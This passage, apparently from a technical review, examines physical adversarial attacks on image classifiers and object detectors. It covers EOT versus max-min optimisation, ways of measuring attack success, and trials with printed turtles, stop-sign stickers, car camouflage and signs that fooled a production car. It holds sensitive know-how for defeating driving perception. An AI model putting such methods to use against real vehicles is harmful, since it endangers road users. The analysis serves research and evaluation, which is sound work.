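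Most of the improvement came from the horizontal flip and the crop. The brightness change and gamma correction barely affect these networks. Under EOT, for example, LeNet's accuracy was 7.7% on the original version, 8.2% after the brightness change and 7.9% after the gamma correction. Three of the six versions are therefore near-duplicates, and equal weighting gives them half the total weight. An attacker could still use EOT but give these three less weight, which might produce part of the same gain.

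The gains were smaller when Wang and colleagues randomized the transformations, applying most of them with a probability of 0.8 and varying the size of the crop. Group success rose by 1.7 to 3.2 points, and the success rate on the original version fell by about 1.5 to 1.8 points. In another test, they added a 30-degree rotation to the six fixed versions, and group success rose by 3.1 to 5.7 points.

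A max-min attack can lower average success much more when the task is very hard. In the related experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for one perturbation that would fool GoogLeNet on ten different images. The max-min attack raised group success, which requires fooling the network on all ten images, from 0.4% to 2.4%, but average success fell from 59.0% to 45.5%. With groups of five images, group success rose from 19.6% to 33.7% and average success hardly changed.

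### Searching for several harmful rotations

Miao and colleagues attacked networks that read a *point cloud*, a list of positions on an object's surface. They moved the corners of the small triangles that make up a digital object, aiming to make the network output a chosen label. Their max-min method, called MaxOT, searches for rotations under which the attack does badly:

1. Fit a statistical model to the losses of all rotations tried so far.
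2. Use the model to choose a promising rotation to start from.
3. Adjust that rotation by gradient steps to make the attack's loss as high as possible, and add the result to a set.
4. Repeat until the set has the desired number of rotations.

The attack then changes the object to lower its average loss over the set, and searches again.

Steps 1 and 2 are a form of *Bayesian optimization*, which chooses each trial by considering both the predicted loss and its uncertainty. Suppose the highest loss so far is 2.1. The model predicts a loss of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 for one untried rotation, and 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0 for another. The expected improvement over 2.1, counting any shortfall as zero, is about 0.008 for the first rotation and 0.17 for the second. The search starts from the second because its greater uncertainty gives it a larger expected improvement.

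The starting point matters because a search from a random one often ends at a low local maximum of the loss. Averaging over the set keeps the attack from improving the object at one rotation while making it worse at another.

In the paper's formula, MaxOT chooses a subset of transformations to maximize the mean loss. Under the formula as written, the best subset would contain only the worst transformation, since adding a milder one can only lower the mean. The chosen transformations vary because the search procedure fixes the number of rotations and starts each search from a different place.

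The table gives success rates under rotation for three networks, including a version of MaxOT that starts from random rotations.

| Network | EOT | MaxOT, random starts | MaxOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.2% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| PointNet++ | 74.3% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| DGCNN | 65.7% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

About 70% of the gain over EOT remained without Bayesian optimization. All three methods changed the objects by nearly the same amount, whether measured by the distance between the surfaces or by their curvature, so larger perturbations do not explain the gain.

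Attacks built with either objective performed worse when they had to resist rotation. Without that requirement, the attack succeeded on PointNet 98.5% of the time, and the average distance between the original and altered surfaces was less than half as large.

Miao and colleagues also report that MaxOT reached a higher success rate in a few iterations than EOT did in many, and they call it more efficient. But each MaxOT iteration includes the inner search, and every gradient step in that search requires another pass through the network. If the search looked for five rotations with ten steps each, one iteration would need about 55 passes, compared with five for EOT over five random rotations. Counting iterations therefore understates how much computation MaxOT needs. The result suggests that running EOT for longer would not match MaxOT's success rate, though EOT with many more rotations per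 iteration might do better.

### Fifty printed objects for each method

Miao and colleagues then 3D-printed 100 of the altered objects, 50 from MaxOT and the corresponding 50 from EOT. They scanned each print in 3D and gave the point cloud to PointNet. The success rate was 80.12% for MaxOT and 72.36% for EOT, only 2 to 4 percentage points below the simulated results.

The 7.8-point difference is too uncertain to establish that MaxOT works better physically. If each object counts as one success or failure, the standard errors are about 5.6 points for MaxOT and 6.3 for EOT. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −9 to +24 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 470 objects per method.

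Both methods were tested on the same objects, which can make a comparison more precise. The two rates correspond to roughly 40 successes out of 50 for MaxOT and 36 for EOT. In the most favorable case for MaxOT, it succeeded on all 36 objects where EOT did and on four others. Even then, if the methods were equally good, a difference at least this one-sided would arise by chance 12.5% of the time.

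Fifty objects with one result each could produce rates of 72% or 80%, but not 72.36% or 80.12%. The paper does not explain how it calculated the rates, but each object may have had several scans or several random samples of points. Repeated measurements would reduce the noise for each object, so the true uncertainty could be smaller than these calculations indicate, although the number of independent objects would stay the same.

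The test also leaves out most of what makes photographs difficult, because a point cloud records shape, and lighting, surface color, shadows and background do not affect it the way they affect an image. The main physical errors came from the printer and scanner. The results are good evidence that these altered shapes survive manufacture, but weak evidence about a printed sign in front of a camera.

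### Training a network to remove the perturbation

Wu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Adversarial Transformations*, trained a small network to counter the attack by changing the attacked image so that the classifier gives the correct label again. The network's training loss has three parts: the classifier's loss on the changed attacked image, the classifier's loss on the original image after the same change, and a penalty for changing the attacked image too much. The second part prevents the network from countering the attack by destroying the image.

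During training, the attacker updates the perturbation for ten steps to overcome the network, updates the network for one step to undo the perturbation, and repeats this cycle ten times. The attacker then freezes the network and makes the final perturbation, which has to raise the classifier's loss both with and without the network's change. Because the network is now frozen, the attack optimizes a sum over two fixed views rather than a full max-min objective, although worst-case training produced one of the views.

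The network learned to blur, sharpen and recolor images. It has only two layers, and each applies the same local operation at every position, so it can't rotate or enlarge an image. The experiment therefore has little to do with viewpoint.

Wu and colleagues measured how well perturbations made for one ImageNet classifier fooled others, using the same perturbation limit for every attack. Against six defenses, the attack with learned distortions had an average success rate of 78.4%, compared with 72.1% for an attack that used rescaled pixel values and 71.2% for one that used random resizing and padding. Against undefended models, the learned distortions usually did better than fixed or random ones. One exception was when the source model was ResNet v2 and the target was Inception v3, where the attack with learned distortions had a success rate of 64.3% and the one with random resizing and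 padding had 66.3%.

Using a larger filter in the first layer of the distortion network lowered the attack's success rate from 52.9% to 31.6%, with Inception v3 as the source and Inception v4 as the target. The basic attack, which has no distortion network, reached 32.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the larger network learned to undo the particular perturbations it saw in training. Making the final perturbation resist that network then did not help it fool other models.

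Adding the learned distortions to an attack that already combined several image transformations with a better optimizer produced a further gain of zero to 5.2 points, and never more than 1.6 with Inception v3 as the source. Simpler methods could therefore achieve much of the original advantage.

### Camouflage for vehicles

More recent work on camera images has moved from sampling views equally to sampling harder ones more often. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that used three viewing angles equally often but frequently failed at 22.5 degrees. Changing the ratio to 3:1:1 raised that angle's share from 33% to 60%, and the paper reports that this improved overall performance. The objective is still an average, but the attacker adjusts its weights after seeing where the attack fails.

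In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) automated this adjustment for patterns that hide a car from object detectors. They divide the camera angles, distances and lighting conditions into bins and keep a difficulty score s for each one. Each time the attack draws a bin, the bin's new score is half the old score plus half the current loss, which is high when the detector still finds the car. The attack draws each bin with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), and they set τ to 1.

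If the scores equaled the current losses, this sampling would follow the gradient of

τ × ln(Σ e^(Lᵢ/τ))

where Lᵢ is the loss in bin i. Apart from a constant, this is the exponential tilt described earlier with t = 1/τ. Lou and colleagues present it as an efficient way to optimize a bound on the worst case, because the expression is never below the largest loss.

With τ = 1, however, the bound may be very loose. The loss comes from the detector's confidence, which is between 0 and 1 for a single image. If the scores track single images, the hardest bin is eventually at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as the easiest. With 100 bins, the bound can exceed the largest loss by as much as 4.6, several times the range of the confidence. In that case, the objective is closer to the average than to the maximum. If the scores instead track the sum over a batch of eight images, the hardest bin could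 be almost 3,000 times as likely as the easiest.

The starting scores also affect which bins are drawn. Every bin begins at 10, and a first visit lowers its score to between 5 and 5.5 if the loss is at most 1. An unvisited bin is then roughly 90 to 150 times as likely to be drawn as one visited once. Early on, the method therefore mostly spreads its draws over all the bins, which could help even an attacker optimizing the plain average.

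Lou and colleagues tested the patterns on 4,320 simulated images and six detectors. Average precision, a detection score that an attacker wants to lower, was 0.613 on average for the unaltered car, 0.133 for the best rival method and 0.068 for theirs. They also report that their method beat the best rival in a test with printed stickers on a toy car.

These are large improvements, but the attacks differ in more than their sampling. The new method also uses a more realistic reconstruction of the car, separates the surface color from the lighting and generates matching backgrounds. The same group's earlier attack scored 0.032 on the detector used to design the patterns, and the new one scored 0.023. On the other five detectors, the average fell from 0.182 to 0.077. Most of the gain was on detectors not used to design the patterns, and both better rendering and harder sampling could have contributed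 to it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem when they compared ways to combine gradients from several detectors in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They put rival combination rules into their own rendering and attack procedure, so that differences between renderers would not affect the comparison. A comparison of EOT and max-min attacks on vehicles could use the same design.

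### What the comparisons hold constant

| Comparison with averaging or random transformations | Perturbation size | Transformations | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Same limit | Same list | Nearly equal |
| Miao and colleagues | Nearly equal measured changes | Rotations for both | Extra inner search for MaxOT |
| Wu and colleagues | Same limit | Learned distortions against fixed or random ones | Extra training for the distortion network |
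| Lou and colleagues | Camouflaged area may differ | Different simulated views and lighting | Differs between methods |

Even when both attacks have the same perturbation limit, the choice of limit can favor one objective. When Wang and colleagues attacked several models at once, the max-min attack had its largest advantage at moderate limits. Transformations should show the same pattern, because with a tiny limit neither attack can succeed in the hardest view, and with a very large one both succeed everywhere. A comparison at a single limit therefore doesn't establish how large the advantage usually is.

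The choice of loss is another possible confound. Wang and colleagues used the margin between the correct label's raw score and the highest other score, and widening it in favor of the wrong label improved the attack's objective up to a cap of 50. Much of EOT's optimization could therefore have gone to transformed images that already fooled the network, and a lower cap would have reduced this. Miao and colleagues used a targeted log loss, which already emphasizes hard views, and still found a gain of 6 to 10 points in simulation. The loss is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although MaxOT also used more computation.

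### A better objective or better optimization

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on four networks each, and the max-min attack had a higher average success rate than EOT in 11 of the 12 comparisons. EOT is meant to maximize that average under the same limit, so in those 11 cases it had not found the best perturbation. Either 20 steps were too few, or the margin loss was a poor substitute for the success rate.

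Lou and colleagues observed that three EOT-based attacks failed at similar camera angles, which they attribute to the car's shape and the parts without camouflage. They propose that during optimization, gradients from easy views dominate early on and lead the pattern to a solution from which it can no longer improve in the hard views. Gradients from different views can also partly cancel when averaged. For example, (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) average to (0.1, 0.3), which is much shorter than either. Liu and colleagues describe a similar conflict between detectors.

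Neither explanation requires the attacker to optimize for the worst view. Drawing hard views more often might help the attack reach a better average. An attacker can separate this sampling benefit from the effect of changing the objective by reweighting the losses. If a hard view is drawn three times as often as it would be under the original distribution, dividing its loss by three leaves the average objective unchanged, so any remaining benefit comes from better sampling. The 3:1:1 ratio and the difficulty scores do not include this correction, so they change both the objective and the sampling.

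In Wang and colleagues' main result, the weights must have caused the difference between the attacks, not sampling, because both attacks used all six versions at every step. But the weights changed both the objective and the path that the perturbation took. One could separate these effects by optimizing with max-min weights first, then switching to equal weights and continuing until the average stops improving. If the attack then lost its gains on the hardest version, the max-min objective itself would be responsible for them. If it kept them, EOT would only have needed a better starting point.

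## Ways of measuring success across many views

A max-min attack's measured advantage over EOT depends partly on the success measure. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, the max-min attack beat EOT by an average of 5.7 percentage points in group success but only about one point in mean success.

The table lists six measures. S is 1 if the attack achieves its goal on a given example in a given view, and 0 if it doesn't.

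| Measure | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | Mean of S over examples and random views | How often the attack works in a random view |
| Group success | Mean, over examples, of the lowest S in a fixed set of views | How often the attack works in every view |
| Worst-bin success | Lowest, over bins of views, of the mean of S in the bin | How well the attack works in the hardest range of views |
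| Destruction rate | Share of working attacks that fail after a transformation | How much of a digital attack the transformation undoes |
| Angle-weighted rate | Integral over θ of w(θ) × success rate at θ | How often the attack works if angles occur with frequencies w |
| View-and-model average | Mean of S over views, classifiers and perturbation limits | How often the attack works on a random pairing of view and classifier |

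### Averages over views

Athalye and colleagues call mean success over random views *adversariality*. For one perturbed image x′, it is

mean, over t drawn from T, of C(t(x′), target label)

where C is 1 if the model gives t(x′) the target label and 0 otherwise. EOT with a log loss does not maximize this directly, which is why it selected perturbation B in the earlier example.

The mean also depends on how often each view occurs in the test. *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for patches that object detectors mistake for a stop sign. It multiplies the success rate at each angle θ by a weight w(θ) and integrates over the angles, with weights that integrate to 1. Suppose a patch works 90% of the time within 30 degrees of head-on, 40% of the time between 30 and 60 degrees, and never beyond that. With equal weights, its overall rate is 43% over angles of up to 90 degrees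 either way and 56% over angles of up to 70 degrees. If the weights instead match a camera that has 80% of its views within 30 degrees and the rest between 30 and 60, the rate is 80%.

Ji and colleagues simulated every degree from −90 to 90 but photographed printed patches only from −70 to 70, in steps of 10. If the patches rarely worked at angles beyond ±70 degrees, the narrower range alone would make the physical success rates higher than the digital ones.

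*VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) attacks classifiers by projecting a faint pattern of light onto an object. It averages success over 20 camera positions, three classifiers and three limits on the visible change. An average of 75% over three classifiers could mean that the pattern fools each one in three quarters of the views, or that it always fools two and fools the third in a quarter of the views. An attacker facing a camera that runs only one of these classifiers needs the separate rates.

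### Every view and the hardest views

Group success falls as the set of views grows. If an attack works 99% of the time in each view, independently of the others, it works in all six of a set of six views 94% of the time, and in all 100 of a set of 100 views 37% of the time. Two group success rates are therefore comparable only if they cover the same views.

Worst-bin success is a less strict measure. The tester sorts the views into bins, such as ranges of distance, and reports the lowest bin average. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used five-meter bins to test printed stickers meant to hide a stop sign from a detector. One attack, RP2, succeeded 100% of the time at 25 to 30 meters but 10% at 5 to 10 meters. Its mean over all six bins was 57%.

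With few photographs per bin, the lowest bin average tends to underestimate the true success rate in the worst bin. For example, if an attack succeeds 80% of the time in each of six bins and the tester takes ten independent photographs per bin, the lowest measured success rate will be about 63% on average.

### The share of attacks that a camera destroys

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measures how often printing and photographing an image undoes a digital attack. It starts with the images that the model labels correctly when unaltered and incorrectly when perturbed. The *destruction rate* is the share of these that the model labels correctly again after the transformation.

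The images were printed, photographed with a phone and cropped automatically. Each attack could change pixel values by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Photographing destroyed 12.5% of the attacks that used a single gradient step and 72.2% of those that used many small steps toward the least likely label. Before printing, the many-step attack was much stronger, cutting the model's accuracy to 1%, compared with 36% for the single-step attack. In the photographs, accuracy was 60% under the many-step attack and still 36% under the single-step one.

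A weak attack can have a low destruction rate, since it may have fooled the model on only a few images before they were transformed. The formula also does not include whether the model would recognize a photograph of the unperturbed image, so if camera blur causes an error, the attack still counts as having survived.

### Failures without any attack

An untargeted success rate includes mistakes the classifier would make without an attack. In the flat-image test by Athalye and colleagues, the model classified only 70% of unperturbed views correctly, so a perturbation that had no effect would have an untargeted success rate of about 30%.

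These errors were concentrated in some of the images. The standard deviation between images was 36.4 points, and it would have been 45.8 points if the model had always been right on 70% of the images and always wrong on the rest. A tester who happens to choose difficult images could therefore get a baseline error rate much higher than 30%.

Targeted success rates need little correction, because the model gave the target label to only 0.01% of views of the unperturbed images. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) similarly reports that no model gave an unaltered stop sign the target label as a camera approached it. This is a suitable baseline for a targeted attack, but it does not measure how often the models gave the sign other wrong labels.

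Subtracting the detector's miss rate on clean images can reverse a conclusion about how distance affects an attack. In the stop-sign photographs by Lu and colleagues, the iterative perturbation raised YOLO's miss rate by 36 percentage points at 0.5 meters and by one point at 1.5 meters. Without the subtraction, the attack would seem slightly stronger at 1.5 meters, where YOLO missed slightly more of the perturbed signs.

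Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, similarly found that detection scores for life-sized cardboard figures generally fell as the camera moved away, even without an adversarial patch. Each distance therefore needs its own baseline. The team displayed the patches on a screen in front of the figures and compared them with a blank screen and random noise.

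Testing a patch of random noise shows how much any patch would achieve just by covering part of the person. In a digital test on the detector DETR, an established patch design cut average precision from 100 to 51, but random noise cut it to 78, so nearly half of the drop did not require a designed pattern. On YOLOv2, the detector the patch was optimized against, the patch cut average precision to 25 and noise cut it only to 92.

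Subtracting the baseline error rate from the untargeted rate is still approximate, because an attack can also correct errors. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 views, and the attack makes 50 of those wrong but corrects 10 of the other 30. The untargeted rate is 70%, which is 40 points above the 30% baseline, although the attack caused 50 errors. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) counts a frame as a success only if the model reads the sign correctly without the attack and incorrectly with it. Its formula divides these successes by all frames, which gives 50% here; dividing by the 70 views the model originally got right would give 71%.

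This count requires capturing the same view with and without the attack. That is easy with a screen or projector, which can switch the pattern off, but hard when the attack is a sticker on a sign and the camera is in a moving car.

Han and colleagues define the true label as the one a classifier gives most often across the unattacked views, and they count any other label as an untargeted success. Their formula does not subtract a baseline, so if a classifier already gave a different label in a fifth of the test views, a pattern with no effect would score 20%.

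### Five frames and the system's decision rule

A system that processes video has to combine information from multiple frames. Suppose a camera passes once through each of the five views in the earlier example, where A succeeds with probability 0.99 in four views and 0.10 in the fifth, and B succeeds with probability 0.75 in all five. If the outcomes are independent across frames, A succeeds in every frame with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.10, and B with probability 0.75⁵.

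| The attack succeeds in | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one frame | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A majority of frames | 99.9% | 89.6% |
| All five frames | 9.6% | 23.7% |

The measure that matters depends on the system's decision rule. If one wrong frame is enough to fool the system, the choice between A and B hardly matters. If the system takes a majority vote, the attacker should print A, but B is better if the attack has to work in every frame.

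B's advantage in the last row also requires that every drive include A's difficult view. If each frame were drawn at random from the five views, about a third of the drives would not include that view. A would then succeed in all five frames 35% of the time, more often than B.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some commercial cars store a sign in memory once they have detected it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past its former position. Three of the four car models still responded to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once.

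They turn this into two formulas. Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in distance segment i:

success at hiding a sign = product of fᵢ^k

success at faking a sign = 1 − product of (1 − fᵢ)^k

The exponent k is the number of chances the car has to store the sign in each segment. It equals d/(n·v·t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, n is the number of segments, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If the car can detect the sign over 30 meters, divided into six segments, and travels at 10 meters per second and needs half a second to store a detection, k is 1. RP2's chance of hiding the sign is then 0.65%, although its mean success is 57%. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged this chance over several speeds and storage times and obtained 6.6%.

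Earlier studies had often called a hiding attack effective if it worked in most segments. The new formulas can also change which attack looks stronger. Of two attacks from the same earlier work, one that hid a sign had a higher average over frames than one that faked a sign, but its estimated success against a car with this kind of memory was only 45%, compared with 88% for the faking attack.

In other driving tests, the choice of measure made less difference. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports both the share of frames in which a patch worked and its success per scenario. Using the patch against a model it was not optimized for lowered the first by 15.8 points and the second by 14.6.

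The order of the frames matters if a system ignores brief errors. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) therefore measures how many consecutive frames an attack succeeds in, using 8 to 12 frames per trial, half a second apart. If a system acts only after three consecutive frames give the same result, A succeeds 98% of the time when its difficult view comes last and 10% of the time when it comes in the middle. B succeeds 63% of the time in either case.

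### Correlation between frames

Frames from one drive are not independent, because they share the same printed copy, background and weather. As an extreme case, suppose we represent these shared conditions by one random number between 0 and 1, drawn once per drive, and the attack works in every view whose success probability exceeds that number. The mean success rates stay the same, but B now works in all five frames or in none. Its chance of working in all five therefore rises from 24% to 75%, and its chance of working in at least one falls from 99.9% to 75%.

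A's chance of working in all five frames rises only from 9.6% to 10%, which is its success rate in the difficult view. An attack cannot work in every view more often than it works in the hardest one, regardless of how the frames are correlated. The worst-view rate is therefore an upper limit on success against a system that needs only one correct frame.

Attack success is also correlated across transformed versions of an image. For the fully connected network under EOT, multiplying the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured for the six versions gives 38%, the group success rate expected if the versions were independent. The actual rate was 56%, and it could not have exceeded 78%, the success rate on the hardest version. Some images were probably easy to attack in every version.

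### How selection inflates a rate

A tester who chooses the views after seeing the results can make almost any attack look strong. RP2's mean success would be 88% instead of 57% if the report covered only distances of 15 to 30 meters. Reporting only selected video frames has the same effect. Bagley and colleagues complain that physical tests often present isolated successes, which don't show where a patch fails.

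Choosing the best of several perturbations also inflates the measured success rate if the tester reports the result from the same views used to choose it. Suppose ten perturbations all have a true success rate of 80%, and the tester tries each in 100 independent views. The best of them will appear to succeed about 86% of the time, but it will average 80% in new views. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by choosing the strength of each perturbation on one set of random transformations and measuring its success on another.

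Testing on new views from the same range doesn't measure success outside it. For one object, Han and colleagues' test cameras were in new positions, but all were 63 to 75 centimeters away and at most 57 degrees to the side, so the results don't show whether the pattern would work from two meters. The tester should therefore set the range in advance, based on where the real system has to operate.

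Selecting images before a test can be legitimate, but the result then applies only to images like those selected. Kurakin and colleagues repeated their experiment with images that the model labeled correctly when unaltered and confidently mislabeled when perturbed. The single-step attack then succeeded in 95% of photographs, compared with 64% for randomly chosen images. An attacker who can choose the image might expect the higher rate. For the many-step attack, the same selection lowered the rate from 40% to 12.5%, perhaps because the perturbations that caused the most confident errors on digital images relied on details too fine to survive printing.

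Measured success rates can also depend on which images or patches are included. Kurakin and colleagues dropped up to 10% of images in one experiment because the software could not find the markers it used for cropping. If 10% were dropped and the attack would have failed on all of them, a 64% success rate on the remaining images would be about 57% overall. Ji and colleagues describe the 25 matched pairs of patches in their physical test as carefully selected but do not explain how they chose them, so their rates may not apply to a typical patch.

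### A minimal report

A reader needs at least five items to interpret a success rate. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Mean success | 68%, with equal weight for each distance bin |
| Worst bin | 31%, at 5 to 10 meters |
| Errors without an attack | 6% overall and 12% at 5 to 10 meters |
| Number of objects | 12 separately printed signs |
| Number of views | 60 per sign, ten in each of six bins, all chosen in advance |

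The numbers of objects and views should be reported separately because extra views of one object provide little information about other objects. Han and colleagues ran 180 untargeted trials on each of five scenes, or 900 in total. If all 900 were independent, a success rate of 75% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But if success varied as much between scenes as it did between the simulated objects in Athalye and colleagues' experiments, the standard error would be about 10 points, and photographing each scene from more positions would barely reduce it.

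## Trials with printed objects, road signs and cars

The first printed adversarial examples used perturbations optimized for a single view, without any transformations. Kurakin and colleagues photographed each print with a phone held nearly straight on, and software used printed markers to warp, crop and resize the photograph to the shape of the original image. Many of the attacks still worked, so printing, lighting and camera noise do not always destroy a perturbation. But the warping removed most of the effect of camera position, and Athalye and colleagues point out that the test did not include rotation, skew, shifts or zoom.

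### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Lu and colleagues also used single-view attacks in their stop-sign test, but they varied the distance. They argued that a car approaching a sign captures many frames, so if a perturbation works only within a small range of distances, the car will read most frames correctly and make the right decision.

The paper's destruction rates match counts over the signs that YOLO recognized without a perturbation at the same distance, so unlike the overall detection rates given earlier, they show which signs the perturbation affected. With the iterative perturbation, YOLO still recognized 21 of 65 such signs at 0.5 meters and 24 of 28 at 1.5 meters, so the perturbation lost most of its effect with distance.

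However, two distances cover little of a car's approach. If the printed sign filled the width of an A4 page, viewing it from 1.5 meters is equivalent to viewing a full-size stop sign from only about 3 to 5 meters. The test also provided no evidence about attacks optimized over many distances, which Lu and colleagues left as an open question.

Two replies followed within months. OpenAI published a picture of a cat, with slightly blurred fur, that a classifier mislabeled at many sizes. The classifier mislabeled a second cat picture, which had obvious artifacts, at many sizes and orientations. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues made posters and stickers that caused a classifier to misread a stop sign from a range of distances and angles.

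In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of those signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers gave no rates because they thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

They attributed the difference to cropping. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each image to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. If the cropping is accurate, near and distant signs look much the same afterwards, so the perturbation doesn't have to work across a large change in scale.

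A detector has to find the sign on its own, and the box it draws around the sign is imprecise. By a common standard, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size meets this standard even if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The perturbation would therefore have to work at many offsets within the box.

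The cropping explanation is plausible, but Evtimov and colleagues had optimized their signs against small sign classifiers, so the signs may have failed on YOLO simply because it is a different network. Testing the explanation required attacking a detector directly.

Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented such an attack, which fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It worked with physical objects, although the perturbations had to be large. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes another attack on Faster R-CNN, in which a person would probably notice the changes but still recognize the stop sign. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attacks on sign detectors are so visible because the camera has to be able to capture the perturbation and because most signs have plain surfaces on which any addition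 stands out.

### A printed turtle and a printed baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested viewpoint more thoroughly, with two 3D-printed objects. They used EOT to color a turtle and a baseball so that Inception v3 would label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. They avoid calling these viewpoints random because they did not sample them from a defined distribution.

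| | Turtle | Baseball | Simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label | 82% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Another wrong label | 16% | 31% | 15.5% |
| Correct label | 2% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Correct label without a perturbation | 100% | 100% | 68.8% |

The turtle's result is very close to the simulated mean, but the baseball's is 24 points lower. In simulation, success varied between examples with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the average of two randomly chosen examples would have a standard error of about 15 points. The two printed objects average 70.5%, which is 13 points below the simulated mean. That difference is consistent with no loss from printing and photographing, and also with a loss of 40 points.

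Results from two objects also cannot show that a higher simulated success rate predicts a higher physical one. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the fit is not evidence of a relationship. With ten objects, the correlation would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Each object would also need its own simulated rate, but the 83.4% is an average over 200 combinations of object and target label.

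The simulated views were probably harder to classify than the photographs. Inception v3 recognized the unperturbed prints in every photograph but the unperturbed simulated objects in only 68.8% of views. Either the photographs showed easier poses or the turtle and baseball are easier to recognize than most of the ten simulated objects.

The physical and simulated results are closer for an untargeted attack. The model was wrong in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs, compared with 98.9% of simulated views. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The perturbation therefore still had an effect in many of the views that count as failures for the targeted attack.

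### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) developed the sticker attack further. Their method, RP2, also optimizes the average loss, here over real photographs of the sign taken at different distances and angles, together with synthetic transformations of those photographs.

Real photographs include lighting and camera effects that a simulation might miss. But the attacker has to take and prepare many photographs of each object, and Athalye and colleagues saw no clear way to extend the approach to solid objects. A change of viewpoint roughly stretches and tilts the image of a flat sign, but with a solid object such as a turtle, it also hides part of the surface and reveals another part.

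When a real stop sign had black and white stickers on it, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in 100% of the stationary photographs and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The mean and worst-view success rates are therefore both 100% in the stationary test. The mean for the drive-by test does not indicate whether the failures were scattered or came from one part of the approach.

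Whether the failures were scattered or came from one range of distances would matter to an attacker choosing between EOT and a max-min attack. A max-min attack could give more weight to a range where failures were concentrated, but it would have no particular view to improve if blur or vibration caused scattered failures. When Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested RP2 as a way to hide a stop sign from a detector, the failures were concentrated at close range.

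*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended RP2 to detectors and found that the original range of physical changes, which had been adequate for cropped signs, was too narrow. A detector processes the whole scene, so the sign's position in the image varies as well as its distance and angle. This finding supports part of Lu and colleagues' objection. The extended attack could make a detector miss a stop sign, and another version used inconspicuous stickers to make it detect a stop sign that was not there.

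### Printed signs and a production car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested speed-limit signs on a production car's sign-recognition system. They had no access to the system's network, so they optimized the signs against their own classifier and hoped the effect would carry over.

Morgulis and colleagues used EOT with random changes of perspective, brightness and size. An earlier method, DARTS, chose a fixed set of transformations in advance. They instead drew a new batch at every step, so an attack with 3,000 steps and 32 transformations per step used 96,000 different ones. Batches of 32 and 256 gave similar results. They also restricted the perturbations to shades of gray, which can pass for wear or sun damage on a black and white sign.

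Their loss stops improving once the target label's raw score exceeds every other score by a set margin, usually between 5 and 50. As with the capped losses described earlier, a smaller margin gives more weight to the views that still fail.

Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the team first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television:

1. They placed a camera 7 to 15 meters away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 15 degrees in the other direction.
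2. From each position, they photographed the altered sign and the corresponding clean sign.
3. They ran the photographs through a second classifier, which had not been used to make the signs.
4. They counted only the positions from which this classifier read the clean sign correctly, and calculated how often it misread the altered one.
5. They kept the signs that it misread more than 90% of the time, about 100 in all, and chose the ones to print by hand.

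The paper shows one sign in detail, at 28 positions. If the classifier labels the clean sign correctly at all 28, the threshold allows at most two failures. So although the optimization used an average, the screening rejected any sign with more than a few bad views, much as the quantile objective described earlier does.

The team then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 kilometers per hour, over several hours of changing light and at different positions in the lane. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. The team counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the target speed limit or its recognition system froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute. They counted a sign as a failure if the car did not respond to it.

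The 40% applies only to signs that passed the screening. All of these had fooled the second classifier in more than 90% of views, but most failed on the car, so the screening score greatly overestimated success. Screening may still have helped the team choose better signs, but they printed none with low scores, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

The successful signs worked on almost every lap, despite changes in speed, lane position and light. The main difficulty was therefore probably the change of network rather than the change of view. Neither averaging over views nor optimizing for the worst view solves that problem unless the attacker also optimizes over several networks.

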